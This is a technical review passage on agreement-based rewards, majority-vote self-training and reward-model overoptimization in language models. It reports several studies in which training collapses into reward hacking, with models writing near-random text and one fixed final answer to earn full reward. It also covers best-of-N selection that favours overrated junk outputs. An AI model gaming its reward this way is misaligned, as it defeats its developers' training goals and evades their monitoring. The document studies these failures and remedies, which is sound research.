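Suppose every text has a utility of 1 against itself, and 1 is the maximum. Then J can't exceed 1, and any model that always gives the same output reaches 1, whether that output is right or wrong. For example, a model that always returned an empty translation would earn the maximum reward. If it occasionally produced a good translation, that translation would share no words with the others and get a reward near zero.

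Exact match shows how training gets there. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Each answer's consensus score is its own probability, and the average reward is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345. Under replicator dynamics, a standard idealisation in which each output grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward, the growth rates are:

| Answer | Probability | Growth rate |
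|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.345 = 0.055 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 − 0.345 = 0.005 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.345 = −0.095 |

At first, the probabilities of A and B both rise while C's falls. As A's probability rises, the average reward exceeds B's reward, and B's probability starts to fall too. A's reward is always higher than B's, so the ratio of A to B keeps growing and A's probability converges to 1. If B is the correct answer, accuracy rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point before it falls to zero. Gradient ascent on the model's logits gives different rates, but A's probability still grows relative to those of B and C.

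*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that, with majority-vote rewards, the answer that is most probable at the start ends with a probability of 1, whether or not it is correct.

The derivation assumes that swapping the candidate and pseudo-reference leaves the utility unchanged, and that every text gets the same score against itself. Neither condition holds exactly for BLEURT, which C-GRPO's experiments use. If a utility also contains a quality score q(y), as COMET does, J includes the average quality of the outputs, so models that always give one output no longer all have the same reward. Even then, a better translation can replace an established one only if its gain in quality exceeds its loss in agreement.

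Ichihara and colleagues report no collapse, but they trained for only one or two passes over the data. In a check on 32 sentences, Llama's Japanese translations improved while their scores became less varied. The variation fell mostly between steps 1,000 and 4,000 of 8,176. These results fit the early part of the process, when the favoured outputs are still mostly better than the ones they replace.

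### Majority votes as rewards

Reasoning tasks give a clearer test because software can check the final answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without using the correct answers. For each question, the model generated 64 solutions, and the most common final answer served as the label. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the label and 0 otherwise. GRPO then trained the model on 32 of the 64 solutions.

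The table shows accuracy before and after training, in percent. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
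| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

When Zuo and colleagues used agreement as the reward, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 rose almost as fast as when they trained it on the correct answers to the same questions.

Part of this improvement probably came from agreement rewarding the model for stopping with a clear answer, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct, so the model had apparently been rambling or reaching the token limit before. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

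The trained models also did better than majority voting had done before training. On AMC, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on a single answer after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy over 16 samples before training. The derivation can't account for this because it treats each prompt separately, so the model would learn to solve a problem only if the correct answer was already its most common one. The model must therefore have learned something from some problems, such as a better way of setting out its work, that changed its majority answer on others it had been getting wrong.

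Zuo and colleagues explain the success on AIME differently. At the start of training, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were the same as if the correct answer had been used. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them didn't match the majority answer even when it was wrong, so they correctly earned zero reward.

The 92% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because most rewards can be accurate even when training reinforces a wrong answer. Suppose that, of 32 solutions, five give the same wrong answer, two are correct and the other 25 all give different wrong answers. Those 25 correctly get a reward of zero, so 78% of the rewards are accurate. But the other seven rewards are wrong. Training therefore raises the probability of only the five solutions that share a wrong answer, and it lowers the probability of the two correct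 ones.

### Collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of reward for longer runs on larger training sets and tested the model on other problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 16 prompts per step, 32 solutions per prompt and a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before this training, on average across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

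When the model trained on 12,000 problems from MATH or 919 from older AIME competitions, rewarding agreement led to the same peak accuracy as training on correct answers. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of what training on correct answers eventually reached, then fell sharply. At 16 prompts per step, this decline began before the model had seen every problem once. Training on MATH for more than two passes also ended in collapse.

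The reward suddenly rose as accuracy fell. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. Because the reward favours agreement among answers to the same prompt, giving one answer to every prompt earns just as much reward as giving a consistent answer to each, and is easier to learn.

A model trained with majority-vote rewards can still reason correctly when its final answer is wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of such training on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly worked out that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. All its samples agreed on 0, so both answers earned the full reward.

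*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models that collapsed this way on mathematics performed about as well as before on programming and general-knowledge tests. It attributes this to the damage being mostly confined to the final answer. A developer who monitored only those tests, or only the reward, would not notice the collapse.

### Why more problems can make it worse

Collapse depends on more than the length of training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards that come only from the model itself, including agreement and confidence. Performance rose and then fell with all of them. When it fell depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched its accuracy, and less on the choice of method or settings. Collapse was less likely with small training sets, even when the model's initial majority answer to every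 question was wrong.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites the finding that training was stable with 128 or fewer problems, while 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. In machine learning, more data usually has the opposite effect, making a model less likely to learn a bad shortcut.

Ding's explanation starts with a problem that has two possible answers. If p is the probability of one of them and each vote uses three samples, the average push on its log odds is

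F = p · (1 − p) · (2p − 1)

The push is 0.048 at p = 0.6, −0.048 at p = 0.4, and zero at p = 0.5. So on each problem taken alone, the model moves towards its current majority answer, as in the derivation for a single prompt.

Ding then links N problems by giving each one log odds of sᵢ + λv. The term sᵢ is specific to problem i, v is a bias shared by all the problems, such as a preference for a certain number, and λ is the strength of that bias. Each sᵢ gets only 1/N of the training signal, so the answers to individual problems settle more slowly as N grows. The shared bias gets a signal from every problem, so its growth rate doesn't depend on N. With more problems, the bias therefore has more time to grow before the individual answers settle.

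In Ding's simulations, all the problems ended with the same answer when

λ² · N · log( F_max / F_start ) > 2.6 approximately

F_max, the largest value F can take, is about 0.096, and F_start is the value of F for the leading answer at the start of training. If the leading answer starts at 62%, the logarithm is about 0.53. The limit is then about 120 problems with λ = 0.2 and about 490 with λ = 0.1. These values of λ are only for illustration, and a developer can't easily measure λ in a large language model.

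In this model, the bias grows only while neither answer to a problem has more than about 79% of the probability. This would explain why training collapses sooner on hard training sets.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Removing the shared bias from its output prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Predictions based on the network's state before training ranked the runs by risk reasonably well, but were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. The theory therefore describes a plausible mechanism, but can't yet be used to choose a safe number of problems.

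### Fewer answers to learn from

Even without a full collapse, rewarding agreement makes a model's samples less varied. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that, for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, the majority answer's vote share rose much faster with majority-vote rewards than with rewards for correct answers, but accuracy did not rise with it. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues call this the consensus trap, in which the model repeats its systematic errors with more confidence as its samples become more alike, and agreement can no longer reveal those errors.

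GRPO's division by the standard deviation strengthens the effect. If 31 of 32 samples give the same answer, the remaining sample gets an advantage of −5.6, whether it is wrong or the only correct one, while each of the others gets only 0.18. Without the division, a vote-share reward would give the lone sample −0.91.

Rare answers also stop appearing. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 28% of groups of 32 samples. Once every sample in a group agrees, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing more from that prompt. The vote-weighted DPO of Prasad and colleagues also ran short of disagreement after two rounds.

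Losing variety can be harmless. In Zuo and colleagues' AMC experiment, the vote and single answers both became more accurate. If the samples converge on correct answers, the variety they lose is mostly mistakes. Without some correct answers to check against, a developer can't distinguish this convergence from the consensus trap, because the vote share rises in both cases.

### Ways to prevent collapse

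Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO:

- **Early stopping.** They held back 1% of the problems, about 174, with correct answers, and used them to decide when to stop. Accuracy on all the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this small set was enough. The method preserves the peak but can't raise it.
- **Labels from a fixed model.** They took the majority answers from the untrained model once and kept them throughout training. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the peak with changing labels.
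- **Easier problems.** They kept only the third of the problems that the untrained model found easiest. There was no collapse in three passes, and accuracy was comparable to training on correct answers for the whole set. Choosing the problems by vote share, which needs no correct answers, also worked.

The derivation shows why fixed labels help. If the pseudo-references always come from the untrained model, each output's consensus score is constant, so an answer's reward no longer rises as the answer becomes more common. A model that gave the same answer to every problem would match few of these labels. Training moves the model towards the untrained model's MBR output for each prompt, which makes it a form of distillation of MBR decoding.

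Fixed pseudo-references also make the effect of a KL penalty easy to calculate, because the best policy multiplies each original probability by exp( cᵢ / β ) and rescales. With β = 0.1, the probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 in the earlier example become about 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08. The correct answer keeps some probability even if it is B. But if the initial majority answer is wrong, a fixed label stays wrong throughout training. *Co-rewarding* compromises by taking its labels from a teacher model that changes slowly, as described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026).

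The success with easier problems shows that the number of problems alone doesn't determine the outcome. A third of DAPO is about 5,800 problems, more than ten times the number at which He and colleagues saw consistent reward hacking. This is consistent with Ding's theory, in which problems with a firm majority answer are less affected by the shared bias. The drawback of using easier problems is that the model trains mostly on what it can already do.

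Rewarding variety directly was less successful. Ding added a bonus for using different answers across a batch, which kept the small Transformer from giving one answer to everything. But its answers to the problems then followed another shared pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still suffered.

Other methods change how votes become rewards. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when the vote is decisive, and also uses votes to identify answers to discourage. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the whole distribution of answers, because a majority label discards everything about the minority answers. C-GRPO with exact match similarly uses the vote share as its reward, which keeps more information than a majority label but, as the derivation shows, still favours the most common answer.

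The votes can also come from a different model. *Co-RL* (2026) compares the two cases for a group of K samples of which C are correct. When the group supplies its own label, the push on the log odds of a correct answer is

sign( C − K/2 ) · √( C · (K − C) ) / K

If three of eight samples are correct, the push is −0.48, so the correct answer becomes less probable. If another model supplies the label and gets it right, the same group gives a push of +0.48. The other model's label doesn't depend on the group's errors, but it helps only where that model is right more often. Li and Hai's correlation of about 0.6 between models from different families suggests that two models will often share a wrong majority.

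### Agreement across prompts

A model's samples can also agree because of how a question is worded. Kim and Kang (2026), in *CPC-GRPO*, try to remove this source of agreement by using several paraphrases of each prompt. The model generates responses to each paraphrase, and a response gets a high reward if it is also probable under all the other paraphrases. Its probability under the paraphrase that produced it doesn't count, since that wording alone may have made it high.

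This works for open-ended answers as well as short ones, because it needs neither a majority answer nor a utility function. Kim and Kang trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B and report strong gains on RobustAlpacaEval, a set of paraphrased instructions. They also tested the models outside the training domain, on OpenBookQA (science questions), AQuA (algebra) and HumanEval (programming). On average, the trained models matched or beat both the untrained models and other methods that use no correct answers.

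Co-Reward, which He and colleagues describe, is a simpler version for questions with short answers. An answer earns one point for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to a rephrased one.

Paraphrasing a question can expose errors that depend on its wording, much as shuffling the options exposed GPT-4.1's reliance on their position, but not a misconception that the model applies to every version. It also doesn't rule out collapse, because a model that gave the same response with certainty to every prompt would still earn the maximum reward.

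## Can agreement and quality scores be combined?

Choosing by agreement favours a model's common mistakes, while best-of-N can pick a rare mistake that the reward model scores highly. Suppose one output in a thousand is junk to which the reward model gives its top score. Best-of-N would output junk for about 1% of prompts with 10 candidates, and for about 63% with 1,000. The junk would get a low consensus score because it doesn't resemble the other samples.

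### How selecting harder lowers quality

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, as in the earlier account of metric bias, true quality keeps rising as N grows. Quality can therefore fall only if there are errors of another kind, such as high scores for poor outputs.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this fall without asking people to judge every output. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard, called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then selected outputs with a proxy and scored them with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N it followed the formula

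gold gain = d · (a − b · d), where d = √KL and KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence measures how far best-of-N moves the outputs from the model's usual distribution, and a and b depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For example, if the peak comes at 16 candidates, best-of-N with more than about 4,200 candidates does worse than a single random sample. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

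Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The gold score also rose and then fell under reinforcement learning. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

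More preference data helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The peak gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports slow growth more strongly than the exact formula. In their theory, the useful KL divergence grows with log M. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N is about log N − 1, doubling the preference data justifies roughly doubling the number of candidates.

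### Remedies that use only the reward

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall with a bound on regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with a good target policy. Without constants and logarithms, it is

regret ≲ C/N + √(N · ε²)

C is larger when the model rarely produces outputs as good as the target's, and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the model's ordinary outputs. Adding candidates shrinks the first term because a good output is more likely to appear, but it increases the second because an overrated output is more likely too. If the reward model in the junk example overrates junk by 1 and is otherwise exact, ε² is only 0.001, but the second term reaches 1 at N = 1,000. A reward model that is accurate on average can therefore still be a poor guide for choosing among many candidates.

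Choosing N well helps, but in the worst case best-of-N's regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible rate is ε. Huang and colleagues achieve that rate with InferenceTimePessimism, which calculates a threshold from the sampled rewards and then accepts outputs at random, with a probability proportional to how far their reward exceeds the threshold. This limits how much more probable any output can become. If the limit is a factor of 20, the one-in-a-thousand junk appears at most 2% of the time, however many samples the developer draws.

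Huang and colleagues tested the new algorithm on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with up to 8,192 candidates per problem. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, best-of-N with a weak reward model, OASST, lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the new algorithm raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N raised accuracy by 12% to 13%, slightly more than the new algorithm did. The comparison gives the new algorithm an advantage, because they used its best setting but did not tune N for best-of-N.

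*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) also makes selection less extreme, using a temperature parameter to move gradually between ordinary sampling and picking the output with the highest reward. Both methods limit the damage from an overrated output, but neither checks whether it resembles the model's other outputs.

### Adding the consensus score to the reward

Jinnai and colleagues add this check in a rule called MBR-BoN, which outputs the candidate that maximises

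r(x, y) + β · c(y)

Here β is the weight on the consensus score c(y). With β = 0 the rule is best-of-N, and with a very large β it is MBR decoding.

In the earlier five-candidate example, A has a reward of 0.60 and a consensus score of 0.625, while D has 0.80 and 0.4375. D wins until β reaches about 1.07 (0.20 / 0.1875), and A wins above that. If each candidate's comparison with itself counts, as it does in Jinnai and colleagues' formula, the threshold is 1.33 instead.

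The combined rule can also find a good answer that both simpler rules miss. For example, a sixth candidate, F, could be a junk answer with a reward of 1.00 and a utility of 0.10 with each of the others. The consensus scores, again without self-comparisons, would then be 0.52 for A, 0.37 for D and 0.10 for F.

| β | A | D | F | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (best-of-N) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | F |
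| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.985 | 1.05 | F |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.10 | D |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.54 | 1.20 | A |

Any β between about 0.74 and 1.33 picks D, the best answer. In this range, consensus counts enough to rule out F but not enough to rule out D for being unusual. A developer who doesn't know which candidate is best has to find the range by testing.

If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, two consensus scores can differ by at most 1, so β is the largest reward advantage that consensus can overturn. A candidate that the reward model overrates by much more than β can still win. β also depends on the reward model's scale, so if all the rewards are multiplied by ten, β must be too to give the same choices.

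### Why not use a KL penalty?

In training, a KL penalty usually keeps a model from over-optimizing the reward. Jinnai and colleagues use the consensus score for the same purpose, since a high consensus score means a small Wasserstein distance to the samples. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) writes the rule as the reward minus β times this distance.

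They also tried a KL penalty. For a rule that always outputs y, the KL divergence from the model is −log π₀(y|x), so the penalised score is

r(x, y) + β · log π₀(y|x)

As β grows, this rule moves towards the most probable candidate instead of the most typical one. It improved only marginally on best-of-N.

One of their arguments against the penalty is that reliably estimating a large KL divergence takes an exponential number of samples. This is true in general but not for this formula, because the model can compute the log probability of a given output exactly. Their other argument, that log probability treats paraphrases as unrelated, is stronger. Log probability is also a sum over tokens, so the penalty tends to be larger for longer answers. For one question about Broadway actors, they report KL values from 627 to 5,870 across 128 answers, with a standard deviation of 1,039. With a spread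 that wide, the penalty can outweigh the reward even when β is small.

A consensus score also has the practical advantage of needing only the texts, so it works with a paid interface that doesn't reveal log probabilities.

### Results with weak reward models

Jinnai and colleagues sampled up to 128 responses per prompt from Mistral 7B and Dolly 3B. They used cosine similarity between embeddings as the utility, three reward models as proxies, and a stronger reward model, Eurus, as the gold standard. They tested on 805 instructions from AlpacaFarm and 1,000 prompts from each of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets.

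For each proxy and dataset, they chose the β that gave the highest Eurus score on 1,000 separate prompts. The correlations in the table are average rank correlations with Eurus on AlpacaFarm.

| Proxy | Correlation with Eurus | β, AlpacaFarm | β, Helpfulness | β, Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-Large | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| SHP-XL | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| OASST | 0.40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

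MBR-BoN got higher Eurus scores than both best-of-N and MBR in most settings across the three datasets. Its proxy scores were lower than best-of-N's, which is expected if it gives up some proxy reward to avoid overrated answers.

OASST and SHP-Large may score on different scales, so the β of 20 for OASST doesn't mean that consensus mattered 40 times as much as it did for SHP-Large on AlpacaFarm. 20 was also the largest value tested, so a larger β might have worked better. Comparisons within a row are safer. SHP-Large needed 40 times as much weight on consensus for harmlessness as for helpfulness, perhaps because its rewards are a poorer guide to harmlessness.

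These differences mean a developer can't copy β from another task. Tuning is still fairly easy, because the developer can reuse the same samples and scores for every value of β. Jinnai and colleagues found that as few as 10 prompts were enough to pick a β that beat best-of-N. But the outputs for those prompts need scores from a more trustworthy source than the proxy, such as people or a better reward model. Tuning against the proxy would always favour β = 0, since best-of-N maximises the proxy's score by definition.

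Consensus should help most when the reward model is weak, and two further experiments support this. The first used different reward models as the gold standard. SHP-Large and SHP-XL have a correlation of 0.66, and when one served as the proxy for the other, the best β was close to zero and MBR-BoN had little or no advantage. When SHP-Large served as the proxy for OASST or PairRM, the correlations were only 0.29 and 0.20, and the best β was between 0.1 and 1.

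In the second, they trained their own proxies on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 AlpacaFarm comparisons and a larger gold model on all 9,600. When the proxy had little training data, best-of-N got worse beyond 32 candidates. MBR-BoN beat best-of-N by the most when the proxy correlated weakly with the gold model and there were many candidates. With 4,000 comparisons, the two performed about equally.

Jinnai and colleagues used Eurus both to choose β and to grade the results. The test prompts were separate from the tuning prompts, but any bias in Eurus would affect both steps. No people rated the outputs, a limitation they acknowledge.

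### Training on the combined choice

Jinnai and colleagues then used MBR-BoN to build preference pairs for DPO. They sampled 128 responses per instruction from Mistral and used OASST as the reward model. They took the chosen response from either MBR-BoN or best-of-N, and always used the response with the lowest reward as the rejected one. They trained on about 9,690 AlpacaFarm instructions and on 5,000 prompts from each Anthropic dataset.

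Averaged over three training runs, the models trained on MBR-BoN pairs scored higher on Eurus than those trained on best-of-N pairs. Both scored much higher than models trained on pairs of two random samples ranked by reward. GPT-4o graded answers to the first 300 test prompts from 1 to 10 and also gave higher grades to the models trained on MBR-BoN pairs. These grades are a useful second check but not a fully independent one, since GPT-4o agreed with Eurus at a rate of 0.71 on AlpacaFarm and 0.75 on the Anthropic data.

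They suggest two reasons for the improvement. The chosen outputs have higher gold scores, and they are more typical of the model being trained. The first reason fits Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen outputs matters most in DPO. The experiment can't separate the two, because MBR-BoN changes both at once.

Consensus affects only the chosen output in these pairs. In the five-candidate example, raising β from 0 to 2 changes the pair from (D, E) to (A, E). The rejected output is still the one with the lowest reward score among 128 samples, the kind of outlier that made poor training data in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. Consensus also doesn't correct the reward model's errors in selecting the rejected output. If the reward model gives its lowest score to a good but unusual answer, DPO trains the language model to avoid that answer. Choosing the rejected output by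 the combined score wouldn't necessarily help, because such an answer would have a low consensus score too.

Jinnai and colleagues don't describe a DPO model trained with plain MBR selections as the chosen responses. Their results therefore support adding consensus to this reward model, but they don't show that the combination makes better training data than consensus alone.

### Giving better samples more votes

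Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues combine the scores differently, in a method they call Optimal Policy MBR. Instead of adding the reward to each candidate's score, they use it to decide how much each pseudo-reference counts. Ideally, the pseudo-references would come from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which is also the policy that DPO aims for. Since sampling from it directly is very hard, they sample from the ordinary model and weight the samples by their rewards:

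wⱼ = exp( r(x, yⱼ) / β ) / Σₖ exp( r(x, yₖ) / β )

score(y) = Σⱼ wⱼ · u(y, yⱼ)

With a very large β, every sample has the same weight and the rule is ordinary MBR. As β approaches zero, the sample with the highest reward gets all the weight, so the rule becomes best-of-N, as long as no other text matches that sample better than the sample matches itself. The full method can also use a different model as the starting point for the optimal policy, but the experiments did not.

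With exact match as the utility, Optimal Policy MBR is a weighted vote. Suppose six solutions with rewards of 0.4 each give the answer 42, and two with rewards of 0.9 each give 40. Ordinary voting picks 42, and so does a vote weighted by the raw rewards, by 2.4 to 1.8. In Optimal Policy MBR with β = 0.1, each solution that gives 40 counts about 148 times as much as one that gives 42, so 40 wins. The choice switches to 42 when β exceeds about 0.46.

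This method also stops the influence of rare junk from growing with the number of samples. Suppose one sample in a thousand is junk with a reward of 1.0, and the rest have a reward of 0.6. With β = 0.1, each piece of junk counts 55 times as much as an ordinary sample, so junk gets about 5% of the total weight whether there are 1,000 samples or a million. With β = 0.01, it would get nearly all the weight. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues prove that the scores approach those of MBR under the optimal policy as the number of samples grows. The guarantee is only as good as that policy, which still depends on the reward model.

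They tested the method on MATH-500 and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using up to 256 samples from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Process reward models scored each step of a solution, and the method averaged these scores to get the reward. The utility was exact match for mathematics and ROUGE for programs.

| Task and generating model | Result |
|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Equal to or slightly better than reward-weighted voting |
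| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Close to best-of-N, which was far ahead of reward-weighted voting |
| MATH-500, Granite 3.3 2B and 8B | Better than reward-weighted voting, especially for the 2B model with many samples |
| MATH-500, Phi-4 14B | Slightly better than reward-weighted voting |
| HumanEval, Granite 3.3, with a reward model based on Phi-4 | Close to best-of-N overall, with an advantage for the smaller model with many samples |

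The best simple rule varied by model, but Optimal Policy MBR usually came close to it or beat it. Tuning partly explains this. Tuning on 500 separate mathematics problems gave β = 0.1 for most models, 0.01 for Phi-4 and 0.001 for the small Qwen model, whose reward model was much stronger than the generator. At β = 0.001, a sample whose reward is just 0.01 higher than another's counts about 22,000 times as much, so the method is almost the same as best-of-N, which is why it matched best-of-N on the small Qwen model.

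The rewards can also help decide when to stop sampling. Each sample adds exp((r − 1) / β) to a running total, where r is the sample's reward and 1 is the highest possible reward, and sampling ends when the total reaches a target. With β = 0.1, a solution with a reward of 0.95 adds 0.61, while one with 0.5 adds less than 0.01. With one setting of this rule, the larger Qwen model generated only one sample for all but the hardest 15% of the MATH-500 problems. The rule failed on HumanEval, where a reward model trained on mathematics gave programs very low scores and the number of samples didn't correspond to problem difficulty.

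Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues did not train models on the outputs their method chose, so their results concern only selection. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) presents QAlign, another method that uses a reward model within an MBR objective.

### Errors that both scores share

Combining agreement and quality scores can correct mistakes only where one score is right and the other is wrong. Using the agreement score can rule out an output that the reward model overrates, if that output is unlike the others. Using the reward model's quality score can recover a good answer that few samples give, or rule out a common answer that is wrong.

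No β can fix a mistake that is common among the samples and also raises the reward. Suppose that A, B and C contain the same false claim, and that the claim raises A's reward from 0.60 to 0.85. A then beats D on both reward and consensus, so A wins at every β. In Optimal Policy MBR, B and C would also count in A's favor, and a reward model that scored the claim highly would give them extra weight.

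This situation is especially likely when the generator and the scorer have similar training. If both favour long answers, for example, most of the samples will be long and the reward model will give the longest of them the highest score. Using another company's model as the scorer probably reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since Li and Hai found correlated errors even between model families.

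Tuning β can hide a bias that the evaluator shares with the combined rule. If both favor the same false claim or the same long answers, the rule will appear to work well. Checking the final answer, running the program or asking an expert is a better test because the result doesn't depend on what either model tends to favor.
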